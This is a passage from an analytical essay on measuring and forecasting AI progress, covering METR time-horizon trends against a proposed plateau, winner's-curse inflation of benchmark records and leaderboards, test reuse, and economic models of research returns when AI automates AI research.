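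The paper's abstract says the data do not support exponential growth, and a version for the machine-learning conference ICML has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The fits support only the more cautious claim in the main text, that the data alone can't rule out either continued growth or a plateau.

### Checking the plateau against later models

Since a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, the ceiling of the single curve is twice its value on 6 June 2025. METR (2026) lists horizons of 94 minutes for o3 (released in April 2025) and 109 minutes for Grok 4 (released in July 2025). A straight line between them gives 103 minutes on 6 June, so the implied ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. The curve may not pass exactly through that point, but a typical error of 5 minutes suggests it passes close to it.

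This reconstruction also shows that matching recent models made the fit underestimate GPT-4's time horizon. A logistic curve with that ceiling and inflection that passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon puts GPT-4's at less than a minute, but METR measured 5.4 minutes.

In December 2025, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon. This was already above the ceiling, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the true value could have been below it. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, for which the fitted curve predicted a horizon of about three hours. After correcting a mistake in its method that March, METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours. Even the lower end of the interval that Cotra reported, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, almost eight times the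 ceiling, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

These results refute a plateau at 3.4 hours. The two-part model was more accurate at first because its forecast stayed close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026. But that exponential was also too low. The table starts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes in November 2025 and uses three doubling times that METR estimated from the same set of tasks.

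| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 10.5 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 13 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 30 hours |

The forecast based on data since 2024 comes closest to 27 hours, although METR measured the 27 hours on different tasks. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, which is a reason to prefer the recent trend. Ge and colleagues were therefore right that a single exponential since 2019 was too simple, but it failed because growth sped up rather than levelling off.

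### How modelling choices move the horizons

In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much its results depended on its methods. It had just corrected a mistake that had lowered or raised horizons depending on the model's strength, and the correction reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The note also covered other sources of uncertainty.

| Choice or source of error | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
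|---|---|
| Which tasks the test includes | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Curve relating success to task length | Down by up to 35% |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the estimated task lengths | Perhaps down 30%, with a plausible range of 0–60% |

Fitting a curve of success against task length can give a model a shorter horizon when its performance improves. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve puts success near 100% on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the horizon.

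Errors in task lengths also tend to inflate the longest horizon estimates, because the tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose lengths METR overestimated. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the standard estimate by 36%, but METR stresses that the method is very uncertain.

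Some corrections lower the horizons, but ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises them by 28–47%, because using only successful attempts makes tasks look quicker than they are.

None of METR's adjustments brings its estimate for Opus 4.6 down to the 3.4-hour plateau. The lowest noise-adjusted estimate, which uses only private tasks and allows for occasional failures on easy ones, is 5 hours 9 minutes.

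The adjustments matter more for the shape of the trend, because many of these errors mainly affect the newest models. Halving only the latest horizon removes a whole doubling, which could make steady growth look like a slowdown. Any bend in the curve would appear first in the newest models, whose horizons are the hardest to measure.

A bend in the curve may also come from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, who do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. The best models' horizons passed through that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. If ability had risen steadily, horizons would have risen quickly during those years and more slowly afterwards.

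### How new tasks change the comparison

A test needs tasks near the limit of what models can do, so METR has to keep adding harder ones. In January 2026, it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and researchers estimated how long the others would take.

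METR reported that the new task set lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so progress seemed faster although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

The implied ceiling of 206 minutes comes from the old tasks, but METR measured Opus 4.6 on the new ones. The new tasks raised o3's measured horizon by 29%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 266 minutes, still below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. Using GPT-5's increase of 55% gives about 319 minutes (5.3 hours), right at the bottom of that interval. The case against the plateau was therefore a little weaker in early 2026 than it looks from the raw numbers. For the ceiling to be consistent with the 27 hours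 reported in November, the change of tasks would have to inflate horizons almost eightfold, far more than any shift METR found in January.

Harder tasks were necessary because the January set had none longer than 30 hours, and METR considered that set's measurements above 16 hours unreliable. But joining results from different sets can give a misleading trend. Growth from 12 hours for a model released in February to 27 hours for one released in November looks like a doubling about every eight months, less than half the pace METR estimated. This may be because the latest tasks give older models shorter horizons, as the January tasks did for GPT-4. Forecasters can avoid the problem by testing old and new models on the same tasks and fitting the curve only to those results.

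The kind of task matters as well as its length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update also included tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had earlier found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. Growth could level off in one of these areas while continuing in another.

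### Plateaus that are still possible

All of METR's measurements so far are consistent with a higher ceiling. The table assumes that horizons follow a logistic curve with an early doubling time of 3.6 months and have now reached 27 hours.

| Ceiling | Doubling time now | Time until the inflection |
|---|---|---|
| 54 hours | 7.2 months | none |
| 270 hours | 4.0 months | 11 months |
| 1,000 hours | 3.7 months | 19 months |
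| 10,000 hours | 3.6 months | 31 months |

A ceiling of 54 hours looks unlikely, because growth would already have slowed to half its early rate. The other three ceilings are much harder to tell apart. Even with 14 models, METR's January analysis gave a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days (about 3.5 to 5.3 months) for the doubling time since 2023.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* treats the Ge paper as the leading example of a plateau that forecasters announced too soon. It also cites United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would flatten out and repeated predictions that growth in solar power was about to level off. These cases show that people can be too quick to expect a plateau, but they were chosen because the forecasts failed. The essay also describes air speed records, which did plateau. They rose through several generations of engines, as new technologies replaced those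 that had reached their limits, and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour.

For people who know nothing about what drives a trend, the essay suggests using Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the current era of AI began in 2019, it had lasted seven years by 2026. Under the essay's assumptions, the chance of it ending within two years is then 2 / (7 + 2), or 22%. But the answer depends on the starting date. If the relevant trend began with reasoning models in September 2024, about 20 months before the essay, the chance is about 55%. Ge and colleagues would have good reason to prefer the later date, because their two-part model treats reasoning as a separate source of growth.

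Both sides agree that a better forecast requires knowing what produces the growth. For air speed, an engineer might have calculated the limits of the last type of engine, but a forecaster would also have had to predict that no country would pay to develop a faster one. Growth in time horizons could likewise level off because developers stop increasing their spending, even if each further gain takes no more work than the last.

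## Leaderboards and record scores

Forecasters usually fit their curves to the best model at each date, and news reports about AI usually give the highest score anyone has reached. Both are maximums, which depend not only on how good the systems are but also on how many systems people tested and how noisy the scores were.

When many systems have noisy scores, the top score tends to overstate the winner's true performance, because systems that got lucky are more likely to come first. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases in which the highest bidder was often the company that had most overestimated the amount of oil.

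### How a maximum grows with the number of entries

Suppose many systems have the same ability, and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 however many systems take part, but the expected top score rises with the number of systems.

| Number of scores | Expected top score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
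| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The values for 10 and 100 are exact calculations from Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The value for 1,000 comes from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The formula gives the expected maximum of n scores as about (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. Each tenfold increase in entries raises the expected maximum by less than the one before.

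To apply the table to a real test, we multiply its values by the standard deviation of the errors in the test's scores. On a 500-question test where every system has a 50% chance on each question, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points. The best of 100 equal systems would then score about 55.6% on average. This is an upper estimate for most leaderboards, because the systems all answer the same questions. If a test happens to contain many easy questions, every score rises and no system gains an advantage.

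### Luck and real differences

Real systems also differ in ability, so more entries raise the record in two ways. They create more chances for a lucky score, and they make it more likely that someone has entered an unusually good system.

Let μ be the average ability, s the spread of ability and e the spread of errors (both standard deviations), and Eₙ the expected maximum from the table. If abilities and errors are independent and normal, then

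expected record = μ + Eₙ × √(s² + e²)

and the part of it due to luck is

luck = Eₙ × e² / √(s² + e²)

The next table uses an average ability of 70%, a spread in ability of 4 points and errors of 3 points.

| Entries | Expected record | Winner's true ability | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.7% | 74.9% | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 82.5% | 78.0% | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 86.2% | 80.4% | 5.8 points |

The part of the gain that came from luck would disappear if the winning system took a fresh test. The rest is a real improvement, and a company that needs one good model would benefit from it. But the average system is no better in the bottom row than in the top row. Developers found a better one by trying a hundred times as many systems, and if that is their only method, each further gain will take many more attempts.

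The record alone doesn't show which kind of progress has occurred, because it would also rise from 77.7% to 86.2% if the number of entries stayed at ten and every system improved by 8.5 points. To distinguish the two, we need the scores of the other entries. The median, for example, doesn't rise just because more systems of the same kind take part.

### How much luck there is in current records

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse on 14 benchmarks. ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art", the usual label for a record.) Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, which had 500 tasks and 173 entries in their February 2026 snapshot. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%.

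Their method treats the existing tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks the test might have contained:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep every system's result on each one.
2. Rank the systems by their scores on these tasks.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on all 500.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences and multiply by √(268/500), or about 0.73.

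The third step measures how much the particular tasks in each draw raised the winner's score. The last step adjusts for scores being noisier with 268 tasks than with 500. Drawing all 500 would treat every small gap in the observed scores as a real difference, though some are luck. With smaller draws, nearly tied systems change places more often. In a simulation where the researchers knew each system's true ability, the winner's score was too high by 1.41 points on average. Their method reduced this error to 0.21 points, compared with 0.46 for full-sized draws.

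For SWE-bench Verified, the method lowers the leaders' scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed system came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in a leading tier that the test can't reliably rank.

Each entry combines a model with the software that runs it as an agent. Both leading entries used Claude 4.5 Opus, as did another entry, which scored 76.8%. Teams can therefore raise this record by building more agents around an existing model, without anyone training a better one.

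The size of the adjustment varies widely between benchmarks, from 0.09 to 3.86 points. It exceeds one point in seven of the 14.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Adjusted score | Systems in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
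| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 |
| WildBench v2 (user requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The largest adjustments are for tests with only 50 tasks. Adding tasks reduces the effect of luck, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues calculate that SWE-bench Verified would need roughly 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected inflation to 0.5 points, and 63,000 to reduce it to 0.1 points.

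They also checked the method on real results by splitting each benchmark in half at random, 200 times. Each time, they picked the winner on one half and retested it on the other. Across the benchmarks, the winner's scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. These errors are larger than those on a full test because each half has fewer tasks.

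The estimate of the inflation is more secure than the list of 13 leaders. If tasks from the same software project tend to favour the same systems, the leading tier shrinks from 13 to four, but the estimated inflation hardly changes. A stricter standard for separating systems expands the tier from 13 to 24. Correcting for the inflation makes any single score only slightly more accurate. In the simulation, the correction reduced the typical error in the winner's score only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because it removes the average bias but not the random error.

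### Small records and the progress they add up to

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Seven of these increases were smaller than the 0.9 points of inflation that Xu and colleagues estimated for the later leaders. They conclude that anyone who claims a new record should lead by more than the estimated inflation.

That is good advice for judging a single record, but it doesn't mean that more than half of the year's progress was illusory. Each record was the starting point for the next, so the 13 increases add up to the difference between the last record and the first. If luck had inflated the first by 0.6 points and the last by 0.9, it would account for only 0.3 points of the total rise, even if each increase was too small to trust on its own.

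### Running the same system again

Xu and colleagues take each system's recorded answers as given, but an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, agent software and settings on SWE-bench Verified, ten times each. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One combination averaged 31.4%, with individual runs scoring between 28.8% and 32.4%. Setting the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero did not remove the variation, because small differences in computation still led the agents to take different steps.

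The standard deviation between runs was often around 1.5 points. With that much variation, a developer who ran a test ten times and reported the highest score could gain about 2.3 points (1.54 × 1.5) over the system's average, more than twice the 0.9 points that Xu and colleagues subtract.

Averaging several runs avoids this, but detecting small gains takes many runs. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), calculations by Bjarnason and colleagues imply that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs would mean 18,000 task attempts.

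### Choosing which scores to publish

Developers can also test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers and the votes are turned into chess-style ratings. In early 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

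"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a simulation in which testing 20 variants of a model raised the expected best rating by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants. The paper also reports two experiments on the live Chatbot Arena site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

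*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the site's operator, LMArena, disputed these numbers. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had assumed. In LMArena's own simulation, a developer who tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gained about 11 points, and LMArena added that even this advantage fades as new users vote on the released model. The identical copies' ratings had overlapping margins of error, so the 17-point gap between them was ordinary noise.

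One simulation showed a 50-point gain from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 points by the expected-maximum formula. That spread would include real differences between variants. The operators simulated identical variants, so their 11-point gain is due entirely to luck and implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they argue that real differences are not a problem, because a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model.

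The operators have the better case on luck. In the standard chess rating system, an 11-point advantage corresponds to winning about 51.6% of comparisons, and further votes reduce the error. But ordinary noise can still inflate a score. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly 21 points, so their standard deviation was about 11, and choosing the better of two would add about 6 points on average until more votes arrived. LMArena has since promised to mark ratings as provisional for models chosen from more than ten variants tested in parallel, until they receive another 2,000 votes.

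Fresh votes can't show whether the chosen variant is better in general or only better at pleasing the site's users. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of data from the site. Raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test of similar requests, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Developers can therefore improve a model for one kind of test without improving it much elsewhere. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the site itself.

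The programmer Simon Willison also objected that the operators' first replies ignored the unpublished scores, which would help outsiders judge how well a company is doing at building useful models. These scores are like the hidden training runs discussed earlier, since no number of votes on the released model would show how the other 26 performed.

### Reusing the same test

Even a developer who publishes every result can adapt a system to a test by using the test repeatedly. If the developer keeps only the changes that raise the score, the system may gradually fit the test's particular questions.

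Choosing the best of 100 equally good systems on a 10,000-question test adds at most about 1.3 points to the top score if nobody sees a score until all the systems are ready. In theory, the gain could be much larger if designers use each score to shape the next system. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes a deliberate attack of this kind, with a gain that grows in proportion to √(i/N), where i is the number of systems tried and N is the number of questions. For the same 100 systems and 10,000 questions, that gain is on the order of 10 points.

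*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited early evidence of overfitting to reused tests from Kaggle, a site that runs prediction competitions, where scores often fell when the organisers switched to an unused test. But a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions, which *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The comparison was clean because the organisers had drawn the fresh and reused tests in the same way.

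Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, ran a similar check on two image recognition tests that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They collected new images for ImageNet and a smaller test, CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

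The rankings, however, barely changed. On ImageNet, the accuracy of the 2012 model AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and that of the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The newer model led AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones. If the progress had come from adapting to the old images, much of this lead should have disappeared.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder, and that reuse was an unlikely cause of the drop. One of their reasons was that later models, which had had more opportunity to adapt, lost fewer percentage points. But that comparison depends on whether the drop is measured in points or as a proportional increase in errors. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of a much older method nearly doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The order of the models is better evidence because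 it is the same on either scale.

A later study, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), explained most of the ImageNet drop. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the new images to the old ones by how often people agreed with an image's label, but they could measure this only roughly. The later study measured it again and corrected for the error, which left about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points unexplained.

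Model rankings can carry over even to quite different images. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that matches ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although their accuracies differed.

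This evidence is less reassuring for language models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) warns that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Language models are trained on different collections of text, some of which may include the test's questions. The image studies give good reason to think that ordinary reuse of a test does limited damage, but they don't rule out test questions leaking into training data.

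### What this does to trends

If luck inflates every year's record by the same amount, the curve is too high but its slope is correct. The ImageNet results were close to this, since old and new models lost similar amounts on the new test. The error in the level was still large. On a more lenient measure, which accepts an answer if the right label is among a model's five best guesses, the best model lost 6 points, equivalent to about five years of progress.

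A growing number of entries makes the slope too steep, because Eₙ rises from year to year. If errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and entries increase from 10 to 100 in a year, luck alone would raise the record by an average of (2.51 − 1.54) × 2, or about 1.9 points. That could account for nearly all of a 2-point rise in the record that year. Conversely, when researchers lose interest in an old, saturated benchmark and submit fewer systems, its record may stall while models continue to improve.

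These effects are small compared with the largest gains of recent years. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 66 points in less than two years. The exam has 2,500 questions, so the standard error of a score is at most 1 point, and an increase from 10 to 1,000 entries would raise the best score by only about 1.7 points through luck. The extra entries also couldn't explain the rise by including unusually good systems. The standard deviation of ability would have to be about 39 points, but the models in the original panel scored within about 5 points of one another. Question filtering and tool use, discussed earlier, matter much more to the rise.

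The same is true of time horizons. If we read METR's "factor of two in each direction" as a 95% range, the standard deviation is about half a doubling. Measuring 100 models instead of 10 would then raise the longest measured horizon by about half a doubling through luck alone. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is less than two months of progress. The longest horizons doubled about five times between early 2025 and November 2026.

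More entries also can't keep a record rising at a steady pace if ability stays normally distributed with the same average and spread. Even if the number of entries grew tenfold every year, the record would rise by less each year. A steady climb over many years therefore suggests that the systems themselves are changing, but it doesn't show how much work the changes took.

### Leads that survive

When one system is much better than another, luck usually has little effect on which ranks first or on the winner's score. Xu and colleagues simulated two systems on a 500-task test. When their true success rates were 50% and 50.5%, the worse system came first 43% of the time, and the winner's score was too high by about 1.2 points on average. When the rates were 50% and 60%, the expected inflation fell below a hundredth of a point, because luck almost never decided the winner. Their correction for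 this inflation still subtracted about 0.18 points in that case, so it can lower a clear leader's score too much.

Some current leads hold up when a test's problems are redrawn at random. *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of research problems in materials science, compared five general-purpose models on 10,000 random draws of its problems. GPT-6 Astra came first in 97% of the draws, and the two GPT-6 models beat the other three in 94%. Even where the order within a group is uncertain, as among the leaders on SWE-bench Verified, the group as a whole may still be clearly ahead of systems much further down.

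The simplest way to avoid the winner's curse for a single winner is to test that system once more on a different set of tasks. The second score does not have this bias, even if thousands of systems competed in the first round. The bias returns if the organisers retest many systems and again report only the highest score.

A fresh test can show that a new system is better, but not how many attempts it took to find. One laboratory might gain 3 points with its first variant, while another gains the same 3 points with its twenty-seventh. Their published scores would be identical, although the second may have spent far more.

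## Studies that measure research effort as well as results

To learn how hard progress is, we have to measure research inputs (the researchers, computing power and money that go into improving AI) as well as results. If a laboratory doubles the efficiency of its AI systems every year with a constant number of researchers, each doubling takes the same amount of work. If its staff also doubles every year, the fifth doubling takes 16 times as much work as the first.

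### The research production function

A production function is a formula that relates what goes into an activity to what comes out. Economists often use this one for research:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is AI efficiency, meaning how much developers get from a given amount of computing power, L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort increases growth in efficiency. Doubling the number of researchers doubles growth if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β determines how quickly gains get harder as efficiency rises. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half as much growth each time efficiency quadruples.

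For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, rising effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty. Writing g_A and g_L for the growth rates of efficiency and effort, this means λ × g_L = β × g_A, so

g_A = (λ/β) × g_L

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, or r: the number of doublings in efficiency that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces. If efficiency grows by 80% a year while effort grows by 40%, r is 2. (These are continuously compounded rates, so growth of 80% multiplies efficiency by e^0.8, or about 2.2, in a year.)

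The same figures don't determine λ and β separately. An r of 2 could come from λ = 1 and β = 0.5, or from λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Both pairs would fit a century of steady growth equally well, but a sudden change in effort would distinguish them. If effort quadrupled overnight, growth would jump from 80% to 320% with the first pair and to 160% with the second. Data from an abrupt hiring boom or freeze may therefore be more useful than data from many years of smooth expansion.

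The value of r matters most if AI systems take over the research. Suppose they can fully replace human researchers, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run twice as many AI researchers whenever efficiency doubles. L is then proportional to A, and growth is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up if r is above 1, but slows down if r is below 1, even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

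This threshold makes sense only if A has a real unit. Suppose r is 0.7, and someone measures efficiency by A² instead of A. The new measure grows twice as fast for the same effort, so r becomes 1.4 and seems to have passed the threshold. But the number of AI researchers that the chips can run still depends on A, the square root of the new measure, so the threshold for the new measure is 2. Researchers avoid this problem by defining efficiency as computing power saved, so that A doubles when developers can reach the same performance with half the computing power. A capability index has no such unit, so an r calculated from index points could be above or below 1.

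### Estimates from past research

Economists studied how research effort relates to results in other fields before anyone did so for AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) compared the growth of several technologies with the number of researchers working on them. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s doubling at that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

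Chip research had therefore become much harder, in the sense that each doubling took many more people. Yet its r was still high, at roughly 5, because doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year, while an 18-fold rise in effort over some four decades is about 7% a year. So a fall in output per researcher doesn't by itself show that r is below 1.

Researchers at Epoch AI applied the same approach to software in 2024. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that the Epoch researchers found r could be above 1, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied between kinds of software.

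Any such estimate for language models needs a figure for how fast efficiency has grown, and the published figures differ widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* re-examines a study by Ho and colleagues (2024), which analysed hundreds of past models and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated efficiency from benchmark scores, using the formula C = k ln F + b, where C is capability and F is training compute. For the most capable models, better methods raised b by 0.297 a year. Dividing by the average k of 0.168 and exponentiating gives a sixfold saving in computing power each year, but estimates from different families of Llama models ranged from no saving to a 50-fold one.

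The last column of this table shows the r each figure would imply if research effort had doubled every year, an assumption chosen only for illustration.

| Method | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical analysis of past language models | 2.8-fold | 1.5 |
| Retraining experiments, extrapolated to large models | 2.1-fold | 1.1 |
| Benchmark scores, central estimate | 6-fold | 2.6 |
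| Benchmark scores, full range | 1-fold to 50-fold | 0 to 5.6 |

If effort had quadrupled every year instead, every value of r would be half as large, and two of the three central estimates would fall below 1. Better data on efficiency would therefore not be enough to determine whether r is above or below 1.

### When inputs rise together

"Research effort" also combines researchers and computing power, which may not be interchangeable. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and laboratories have greatly increased both over the past decade.

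Suppose efficiency grows by 80% a year while the number of researchers grows by 40% and their computing power by 160%. Let each 1% rise in researchers add a% to efficiency, and each 1% rise in computing power add b%. Then 40a + 160b = 80. This holds if researchers explain all the growth (a = 2, b = 0), if computing power does (a = 0, b = 0.5), or if both contribute (a = 1, b = 0.25). As long as both inputs keep growing at these rates, every such combination will fit more years of data equally well. But if AI adds a huge number of new researchers while the supply of chips stays the same, the first combination predicts an enormous acceleration and the second predicts none.

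Growing training budgets make estimates of efficiency less reliable in the same way. Ho and colleagues found a 22,000-fold gain over about a decade, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2025 argument by Whitfill that correcting for growing budgets could reduce that figure roughly tenfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* limits the problem by estimating k within model families, but it had only three families of four models each, which is partly why its range is so wide.

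Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power, a measure called the elasticity of substitution. The table shows how much effective research effort would rise if a laboratory multiplied its research labour without adding computing power, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

| Increase in research labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
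|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.0-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 32-fold | 266-fold |

If the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of computing power soon stops extra labour from helping. Whitfill and Wu show that the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. If it is exactly 1 and the inputs are equally important, r must be above 2. If it is below 1, growth can accelerate indefinitely only if gains get easier as efficiency rises, which they consider fairly implausible.

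They estimated the elasticity from prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a company that can easily substitute computing power for researchers should respond by using far more of it per researcher. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they found an elasticity of 2.58.

Their second version measured computing power by the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages even as chips got cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

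We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each laboratory's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming the number of large experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Yearly records of what each laboratory spent on experiments would help more than a longer series of wages and chip prices.

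Even a laboratory with detailed internal records can face this problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI has reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The company says the rise coincided with both wider use of its coding agent, Codex, and more available computing power.

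### Retraining with old and new methods

Experiments can separate the effects of inputs that rose together in the past. Researchers can train models today with both old and new methods, at budgets they choose, instead of comparing an old model that had a small budget with a new one that had a large budget.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured how much computing power different methods needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text, using small language models of up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Most of the individual improvements it tested, such as a better way to adjust the parameters during training, reduced the computing power needed by less than half.

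The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from all the tested changes, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold reduction in the computing power needed. When the researchers combined the changes in one model, the reduction was only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains that different papers report may therefore considerably overstate the overall gain in efficiency.

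The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew with the size of the task, rising from 7.9-fold to 29-fold when the researchers set a harder target. They estimated it at about 77-fold for 2017 training budgets. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets and adding other improvements, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year.

Since efficiency depends on scale, its growth rate depends on which older method we compare with. The paper gives the example of a series of transformers that all use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each input. Their training budgets grow every year, but the method stays the same. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency rises by about 63% a year, because larger budgets increase the transformer's advantage. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate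 is zero. If research effort grew by 40% a year (continuously compounded), r would be about 1.2 on the first comparison and 0 on the second. A recent method is the more useful baseline for predicting what research will add to current methods.

These results rest on a long extrapolation from small models, and the exact totals are sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with scale. The experiments also leave out better training data and everything invented since 2023. But they can separate the effects of budgets from the effects of methods, which no analysis of historical models can do completely.

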